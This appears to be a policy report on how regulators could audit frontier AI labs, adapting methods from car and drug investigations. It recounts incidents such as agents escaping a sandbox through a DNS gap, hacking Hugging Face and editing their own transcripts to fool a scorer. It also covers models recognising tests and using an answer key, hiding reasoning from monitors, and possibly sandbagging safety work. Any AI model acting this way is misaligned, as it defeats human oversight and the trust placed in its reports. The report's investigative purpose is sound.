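None of these regimes has an equivalent of the event data recorder that most cars carry. The EU comes closest to NHTSA's powers and can impose larger fines, but even there a lab may have deleted a log months before the Commission asks for it.

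### The OpenAI pause as a test

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training was working on a search task, and its internet traffic was supposed to go to a stored copy of the web. The agent found a gap in the filtering of domain name lookups, which turn web addresses into network locations, and used it to reach a public chatbot on the live internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case, its written argument that the training was safe, rested on the assumption that this could not happen.

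OpenAI stopped that training run and "subsequently" decided to pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. The pause ended on 1 October. Accounts usually date its start to 20 September, but OpenAI's wording suggests that the wider pause began somewhat after the training run was stopped.

The public learned of the pause about five days after the incident. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that it came hours after OpenAI disclosed, on Friday 25 September, that it was reviewing separate incidents from the summer in which its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. Someone who read only that account might conclude that those incidents had caused the pause, but OpenAI's report attributes it to the gap in the filter. OpenAI had warned the federal agencies involved.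 It described its safeguards again in November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

OpenAI might have had to report the incident under several rules, assuming that it discovered the problem on the day it happened.

| Rule | Deadline if it applied | Did it apply? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" | Doubtful, since no serious harm is known and the model was still in training |
| EU Code of Practice, cybersecurity breach | 25 September | Unclear; the agent got past OpenAI's own controls, but there is no public evidence that it broke into anyone else's system |
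| California SB 53, critical safety incident | 5 October | Probably only if the agent used deception and showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe |
| New York RAISE Act, 72 hours | 23 September | No; not yet in force |
| UK law | None | No |

California's rule on internal use may be more relevant than its rule on incidents. If OpenAI assessed the catastrophic risk from using this model internally, the state should eventually receive a summary. Outsiders would probably not see it, because these summaries and incident reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services is due to publish anonymised annual reports on incidents, but readers may not be able to identify this one.

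It is not publicly known whether OpenAI notified the AI Office or California, when its staff first saw the agent's traffic, or exactly when its managers decided on the wider pause. The lack of a public notice is not evidence of concealment, because OpenAI may have reported in confidence or reasonably concluded that it had no duty to report. OpenAI also publicly admitted that its controls had failed, which a company trying to hide the problem would be unlikely to do.

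OpenAI was much slower after one of its agents breached a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Fischer and Presta, the company waited a month and then emailed a general public inbox. It later apologised and accepted that it should have shared its early findings instead of waiting to complete its investigation. Novartis had given the FDA much the same reason for its delay over Zolgensma, that its investigation was unfinished.

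The Commission could settle most of the open questions about the September pause with a short request under Article 91. It could ask for the original network logs from the training run, both versions of the safety case, and a list of who learned what and when. The logs are the most urgent because OpenAI may not have to keep them. OpenAI might dispute whether the Act covers a model still in training.

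## Applying the methods to AI labs

The European Commission can demand a lab's logs, but it also needs a way to tell whether any are missing. Most methods that investigators used on carmakers and drug companies have a counterpart at an AI lab. How well they work depends largely on whether outsiders can get evidence without relying on the company. Anyone can rent a car and test it, but a lab may keep its most capable model on its own computers, where no outsider can examine it.

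### Comparing a lab's accounts

California officials learned about the dragging because Cruise had given another agency a video that showed it. A leading lab describes the same model to many more audiences, including the EU's AI Office, government testers, departments that buy its services, outside evaluators and investors. State prosecutors now question labs too. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reports that New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena in June 2026 on behalf of 42 states. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued another in August over the Hugging Face hack.

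Investor documents are another promising source of evidence. OpenAI has filed for a stock-market listing and Anthropic already has one, so both have to describe their risks to investors, and telling investors a half-truth can break securities law. An official could check whether a weakness that a lab admits to investors also appears in its answers to the AI Office. But a general warning that models may behave unexpectedly is poor evidence of a specific problem, because company lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of.

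Reporters have already caught small differences between versions. OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026. According to Fortune (2026), an advance draft of the announcement listed a score of 98.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, but the published page listed 99.99 per cent. On launch day, the page's maths score for a rival Anthropic model fell from 87.8 to 78 per cent within three hours, and later rose to 83. OpenAI said it always checks results before publication and that such adjustments are normal. That is plausible, since some of the scores moved back. An investigator would still ask why OpenAI made each change, particularly as the changes briefly made its model look better.

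The reports on the Hugging Face hack are more useful to compare. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that Hugging Face published code and evidence from its systems, while OpenAI's report was almost all text. OpenAI left out the instructions its researchers had given the agents and examples of the agents' messages to each other, although its staff had shown some of those messages at a security conference three weeks earlier. Neither omission proves concealment, but an official could request both the instructions and the messages.

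Confidentiality is an obstacle here, as it was with Cruise. OpenAI invited two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour, and could redact non-public information from what they published. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that the investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version. The AI Office could ask OpenAI for the private report.

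Labs also publish a system card, which reports how they tested a new model. They may send much the same text to officials and customers, so comparing the versions would not expose information missing from all of them.

### Records outside the lab

OpenAI could not have kept the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face secret, because Hugging Face disclosed it before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. By Forlini's account, Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and a day later its staff found evidence that the agents were theirs. By then Hugging Face had gone to the FBI, according to the AI news site The Decoder.

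Modal, a cloud provider, gave a separate account of the attack, part of which the agents had launched from a Modal customer's computing space. Modal said that its platform was not compromised and that the customer had left an access point open to anyone on the internet, according to Axios' *Second OpenAI agent incident tied to cybersecurity testing benchmark* (2026). Modal has its own reputation to protect, so an investigator should ask for its connection logs as well as its statement.

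These outside records exist only because the agents broke out. When a model misbehaves inside a lab's own network, the lab usually has the only copy of the evidence. For example, on 27 June, about two weeks before the main attack, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board. On-call staff decided the test did not need to stop (Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)). Outsiders know about this warning because OpenAI kept the record and published it.

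Cloud providers can fill some of the gap. If a lab rents computers from a provider, the provider's bills may show when a job ran and how much computing it used, though probably not what the model did. But labs also run their own data centres, and several large cloud companies have invested in the labs they supply. There is reason for caution about such partners, because employees at an engineering supplier part-owned by Volkswagen asked people to delete files.

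Businesses that use a model often keep logs of what they asked and how it responded. Regulators could use those logs to check a lab's claims about how the model behaves in ordinary use. But the logs contain customers' private data, and some businesses delete them quickly.

An AI agent may also edit the record of its own actions, a problem that crash investigators never had. The agents in the July incident looked for ways to alter their transcripts because they believed that an automated scorer would read them. In roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated, they succeeded in places, making it look as if they had run a different command. The alterations METR saw were small, but investigators should still check an agent's transcript against a log that the agent could not write to, such as the network's own record of connections, before treating it as raw data.

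Labs would need to keep such logs long enough for investigators to examine them. Keeping everything from a long training run would be expensive, so a retention rule could cover only safety evaluations, security alerts and the hours around any incident.

### Testing the model that people use

Researchers caught Volkswagen by testing rented cars. A regulator can do something similar with a released model by opening an ordinary account under a name the lab won't recognise. This needs no new powers, but the lab may come to treat the account differently from others. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company trained the model to be more cautious with users it has flagged as high-risk. OpenAI disclosed this feature and has a good reason for it, but a tester who asks hundreds of questions about weapons could trigger it and end up measuring safer behaviour than other users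 get. A regulator should therefore spread its questions over many accounts, and ask the lab afterwards whether it had flagged any of them.

A lab can also submit one model for testing and release another. Something like this happened in April 2025 on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The organisers complained that Meta should have made it clearer that the version of Llama 4 Maverick on the leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Meta's launch announcement had credited a score of 1417 to "an experimental chat version" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

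Meta released a different version to the public. The Decoder (2025) reported that the leaderboard version gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. When the organisers tested the public version, it came about 32nd, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that the rules did not forbid customised models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the leaderboard version's name. Meta's claim was therefore true, but many readers would have taken it to describe the model they could download.

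Meta had tested many other versions first. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) used comparisons collected from the site between January and March 2025 to identify 27 private Meta variants, all tested in the month before the launch. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for images, for a total of 43, and Google had 10. Companies did not have to publish the scores of variants they chose not to release.

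Choosing the best of many scores exaggerates a model's quality even if the variants are identical, because each score is partly luck. Singh and colleagues showed this by submitting two identical copies of one of their own models, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four models from other companies or teams between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. If that is the usual 95 per cent margin, the standard error is about 11 points. The highest score among 27 equally good variants would then be, on average, about two standard errors, or a little over 20 points, above their true level.

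Real variants differ in quality, so choosing among them has a larger effect. Two versions of a bigger model scored 1059 and 1097, and nine other models scored between them. Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation, but they give inconsistent figures for it, about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 from 20 in another. They could not see the scores of Meta's private variants, so they did not prove that Meta published its best one. Several of them worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

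"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 paper about the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, recommended that the organisers publish every score permanently. A regulator could apply the same rule to safety tests by requiring a lab to report each model variant it tested, including those it abandoned.

The regulator also needs to know that the model it tested is the one on sale. A lab could give it a hash of the tested model's weights and another of the released model's. Matching hashes would show that the weights are the same, but they wouldn't reveal the hidden instructions and filters around the model. Those can change its behaviour a great deal, so the lab should disclose them too. Hashes can also differ for innocent reasons. A lab may store the same weights in a more compact form to save money, or keep training until shortly before release. For example, Apollo Research, a third-party evaluator, tested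 a "near-final" version of Astra. A regulator can check whether such a difference matters by asking both versions the same few hundred questions.

An agency should also write some of its own tests. Transformer reports that Astra scored 0.0 per cent for cheating on an OpenAI test modelled on the conditions that led to the Hugging Face hack. Britain's AI Security Institute designed a different simulation, in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs of that simulation, or 12 per cent. The figure fell to 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. OpenAI published both sets of results, but a reader who saw only OpenAI's own would have had a much more favourable view of Astra's behaviour.

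A regulator using an ordinary account can test only the models a lab has released. Testing an unreleased model, such as the internal research prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face, requires the lab's agreement or a legal right of access.

### When the model recognises the test

Volkswagen's software recognised a test from the car's speed and steering. An AI model may recognise one from the wording, for instance because the question is far more specific than anything a customer would ask. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which web research test it was taking, found the answer key and used it.

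Labs regularly reported this kind of evaluation awareness in their 2026 system cards. Anthropic described the rates in Claude Mythos 5 as significant and noted that the model did not always express its awareness. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported significantly higher rates of expressed awareness than in earlier models. OpenAI replayed about 54,000 of its own staff's coding tasks and found signs of awareness in 9.6 per cent of Astra's attempts, against 2.8 per cent for its predecessor. The rate was between 41 and 51 per cent in Apollo's more artificial scenarios. Apollo, which had three days for its tests, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

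Vishwarupe and colleagues define the resulting error as

*ED* = *P*(test) − *P*(use)

where *P* is how often the model does something in each setting. In their worked example, a model schemes against its users in 5 per cent of test runs, and the safety limit is 10 per cent. If it schemes 20 percentage points less often in tests than in real use, *ED* is −20 points and the true rate is 5 + 20 = 25 per cent. The model passes the test and breaks the limit.

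To find out whether a model behaves differently when tested, the investigator has to measure its behaviour separately in test-like and realistic situations, as CARB did with the Jetta on rollers and on the road. Neither repeating the same test nor averaging over both settings would reveal a difference. In an equal mix of the two, a model that always behaves well in one setting and always misbehaves in the other gets the same average, 50 per cent, as a model that misbehaves half the time in both.

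Evaluation awareness resembles a defeat device in its effect, but it can emerge without anyone at the lab intending it, from training on text that describes AI tests or from rewarding a model for high scores. Because no engineer wrote it, the code contains no misleadingly labelled function like Volkswagen's "acoustic condition". Researchers can sometimes find signs in a model's internal activity that it recognises a test. Anthropic found such signs in about 26 per cent of the problems in one coding test and in fewer than 1 per cent of real conversations. These methods are still experimental, and a sign of recognition does not show that the model behaved differently because of it.

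The effect on behaviour is disputed. *The Evaluation Differential* cites an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo in which suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested increased its covert misbehaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), however, cites earlier work in which only five of 25 models showed a gap in compliance of more than 1 per cent, and another study in which expressed awareness had little effect on behaviour. OpenAI also compared Astra with its predecessor only on tasks where neither model had mentioned a test, and Astra still received about 57 per cent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour. This is reassuring, but the check misses any awareness the models did not write down.

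Unlike Volkswagen's test detection, a model's awareness that it is being tested can also make it look worse than it is. In the British simulation, Astra often considered whether its surroundings were fake, and it may have attacked targets because it thought nobody could be hurt. The Institute was wary of relying on this explanation because other companies' models had caused real incidents after wrongly describing parts of their surroundings as simulated.

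A regulator would struggle to treat a model's awareness that it is being tested as a violation, because the lab may not have designed that behaviour. The regulator can more reasonably penalise the lab for failing to disclose it. If a lab knows that its model recognised the test in half the runs, reporting only a 5 per cent failure rate is a half-truth.

CARB's remedy, an unannounced test cycle, helps less here because a model may recognise a test it has never seen. A better approach is to make the test hard to distinguish from ordinary work. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), which has co-authors at the AI Security Institute, presents a tool that measures how easily models can spot a given test. An agency could use it to discard tests that models spot easily. Replaying real tasks, as OpenAI did, is also promising. When another model had to pick the genuine record from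 a pair, it chose the replayed one 42.6 per cent of the time, not far from the 50 per cent expected from guessing. To do the same, a regulator would need access to real user tasks, with names and other private details removed.

### Counting the evaluation runs

Turner and colleagues could find missing antidepressant trials because companies had registered them with the FDA before anyone knew the results. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) describes such registration as "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. It also found that the choice of scoring method could create an apparent safety effect or reverse it. A lab that chooses the method after seeing the results can therefore mislead a regulator even if it reports every run.

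Several recent proposals would have labs commit to their evaluation plans earlier. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends that labs register the types of harm, the sampling method and the decision criteria before deciding whether to release a model. The checklist in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks for a timestamped plan that includes the reasons for excluding any task. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, asks labs what result would have changed their conclusion, and whether they had recorded this publicly or with a credible third party.

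An entry in such a registry might name the exact model version, the test, the number of runs, the scoring rule and the score that would trigger extra safeguards. The lab could add notes later but not delete the entry. Publishing a test in advance might let its questions leak into training data, so the lab could file the plan confidentially with a regulator, or publish only a hash of the plan and reveal the plan afterwards. Labs test models constantly during development, and registering every test would be a nuisance and discourage improvised attempts to break the model. Registration could be limited to tests that a lab intends to cite in a safety decision, with the rest logged automatically.

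A regulator can use that log to check whether a lab's disclosure is complete. Suppose a lab sends a regulator 40 runs of a test that measures whether its model can carry out cyberattacks. The lab has promised extra safeguards if the model succeeds at more than 10 per cent of the tasks in any run, and the model scores below that in all 40. However, the lab's computing records list 52 runs of the same test, so the regulator asks about the other 12.

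| Missing runs | Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The hardware failed partway through | Error messages and no final score |
| 3 | Staff used the wrong settings and ran the test again | Three matching reruns among the 40, and messages showing that staff found the mistake before they saw the score |
| 1 | The computer logged a restarted run twice | The same identifier on both entries |
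| 3 | None; the runs finished normally and scored above 10 per cent | |

Most of these explanations are believable. OpenAI changed Astra's results on a medical test nineteen days after publication because of a misconfiguration, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had a list of corrections within two days. Throwing away a broken run is good practice. The regulator should still read the partial transcripts of the five failed runs, in case somebody stopped them because of what the model was doing.

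The serious omissions are the last three runs, which broke the limit. If the lab had left out three of the 43 valid runs at random, the chance of picking exactly those three would be 1 in 12,341, so selection by score is a far better explanation than chance. The selection may not have been dishonest, because an engineer might have assumed that three unusually high scores came from a fault in the scoring software. Investigators can test this by asking whether anyone also looked for faults in the 40 runs that passed. If a lab checks only its bad results, the ones it reports will look better than they should, even if every fault it finds is real.

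The example depends on the 52 being complete. They come from the lab's own records, which may have gaps even if the lab is honest. Earlier in 2026, METR placed a tester, David Rein, inside Anthropic to look for ways that models could evade control. The weaknesses he found included cloud computing jobs that ran outside the company's monitoring, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026). The regulator could compare the 52 with cloud bills, but a safety test may use too little computing to stand out from everything else a lab runs.

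An outside evaluator's own notes would be a better check. An evaluator that independently knew of ten randomly chosen runs would have more than a 90 per cent chance of noticing a gap as large as 12 in 52, by the formula used earlier for crash reports.

Asking a lab how it assembled its data also works. When METR and Redwood's investigators questioned how OpenAI had assembled its data on the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI invited them back to clarify. The investigators then complained that the data were incomplete, and on a third visit OpenAI gave them a more comprehensive set of transcripts. A small share of the agents' activity was still missing.

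### Insiders and invited investigators

Dinesh Thakur could tell the FDA which of Ranbaxy's data were false and where to look. Many AI lab employees are worried, but what they have said publicly is less specific. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with debates at the two companies, who said that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some sources described models that hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them, and some feared that executives would put profit first.

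OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back even if doing so hurts it.

A regulator could not fine anyone based on this report. The sources are anonymous, and officials could not expect a journalist to name them. Some of the sources may work elsewhere, and Mills does not say that either lab gave an authority an incomplete answer. People who have seen the same data can also honestly disagree about whether a model is safe.

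Regulators could use the report to write better questions. The AI Office might ask each lab for every internal test in which a model has concealed its reasoning since the summer, and for the written objections staff made to any release or training run. California could check whether the same problems appear in the labs' summaries of the risks from internal use. If a lab told a regulator that its monitoring worked well while its own engineers wrote the opposite in the same month, that would be strong evidence of selective disclosure.

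Some employees speak under their own names, so an investigator could ask to interview them. Transformer quotes two OpenAI researchers, Tomek Korbak and Marcus Williams, who voiced alarm when Astra came out. Williams was "very worried" that the model was deliberately underperforming on safety work it disliked. But OpenAI had already reported that Astra was harder to monitor, so Korbak's worry about that trend did not reveal anything the company had left out. A tip is most valuable when it identifies something an investigator can check, such as the name of an evaluation run, its date and the folder that holds the transcripts.

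Firms can also invite outside investigators in, as Cruise did with Quinn Emanuel. The METR and Redwood team took no fee from OpenAI, which makes it more independent than a law firm working for its client. But OpenAI still chose the dates the investigators could examine, and excluded earlier incidents in training and its own handling of the affair. The investigators also knew that a harsh report might discourage labs from inviting outsiders again, a pressure that an inspector with a legal right of entry would not face. They admitted that this had affected judgement calls about drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions.

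### The labs' objections

Labs have good reasons to limit access. The most serious is the security of the weights, because anyone who stole them could run the model without its safeguards. But a regulator rarely needs a copy of the weights. It can do most tests by sending the model instructions and reading its output. It can do the more sensitive ones at the lab, on its machines, with a record of every command and no way to take the weights out.

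Labs have already agreed to access of this kind. The METR and Redwood team spent six days at OpenAI's offices. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all provided access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. But when a regulator works on site, the lab may be able to see the regulator's test questions and train on them. The regulator should either assume that it can use such a test only once, or run it on a secure computer that neither side fully controls.

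Trade secrets are a weaker reason to keep something from a regulator than from the public. A model's raw reasoning could help competitors copy it, which may be why OpenAI limited the quotations. The investigators stated in their published report whether OpenAI had redacted anything else important to their conclusions. A regulator could go further by reading everything itself and publishing a similar statement about what it agreed to leave out.

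Legal privilege could become a bigger obstacle because, after an incident, a lab may have its lawyers direct the investigation and then argue that the findings are confidential legal advice. Privilege generally covers what people tell their lawyers, but a regulator can still request the underlying facts. Network logs and evaluation scores exist whether or not a lawyer has looked at them, so a regulator should request those first.

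An investigation burdens both the regulator and the lab. The investigators at OpenAI had about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files to read. They relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, and used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. A regulator should pay for its own computing and avoid depending on the model of the lab it is investigating. Sending the transcripts to a competitor's model would expose trade secrets. The regulator could instead run an openly available model on its own secure computers, then have people check a random sample of the results.

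### How well each method transfers

| Method | Rating | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing accounts given to regulators, customers, investors and evaluators | Transferable now | Many accounts are public, and an authority can request others from the lab; it fails if everyone received the same incomplete story |
| Records held by victims, customers and cloud providers | Transferable now | They exposed the Hugging Face hack, but cover little of what happens inside a lab |
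| Logs of training and evaluation | Transferable with new powers | Labs have no general duty to keep them, and investigators need a copy that the model could not alter |
| Testing released models | Transferable now | An ordinary account is enough, though the lab may flag it; matching the tested model to the released one needs the lab's help |
| Testing unreleased models | Transferable with new powers | The EU has powers of access, with some doubt about models still in training; elsewhere, testers mostly need the lab's permission |
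| Using good test results as proof of good behaviour | Weak | The model may recognise the test, and nobody can yet measure reliably how much this changes its behaviour |
| Examining the model's code for a hidden trigger | Weak | A trained model has no readable function to find, and methods for interpreting its internal activity are experimental |
| Checking that all evaluation runs are in the file | Transferable with new powers | It needs compulsory registration and computing records that outsiders can verify |
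| Tips from employees | Transferable now | Staff are willing to talk, but a regulator needs specific, checkable details, and legal protection is uneven |
| Independent investigation on the lab's premises | Transferable with new powers | Labs have shown that it is practical, but they still choose the scope and can redact the findings |
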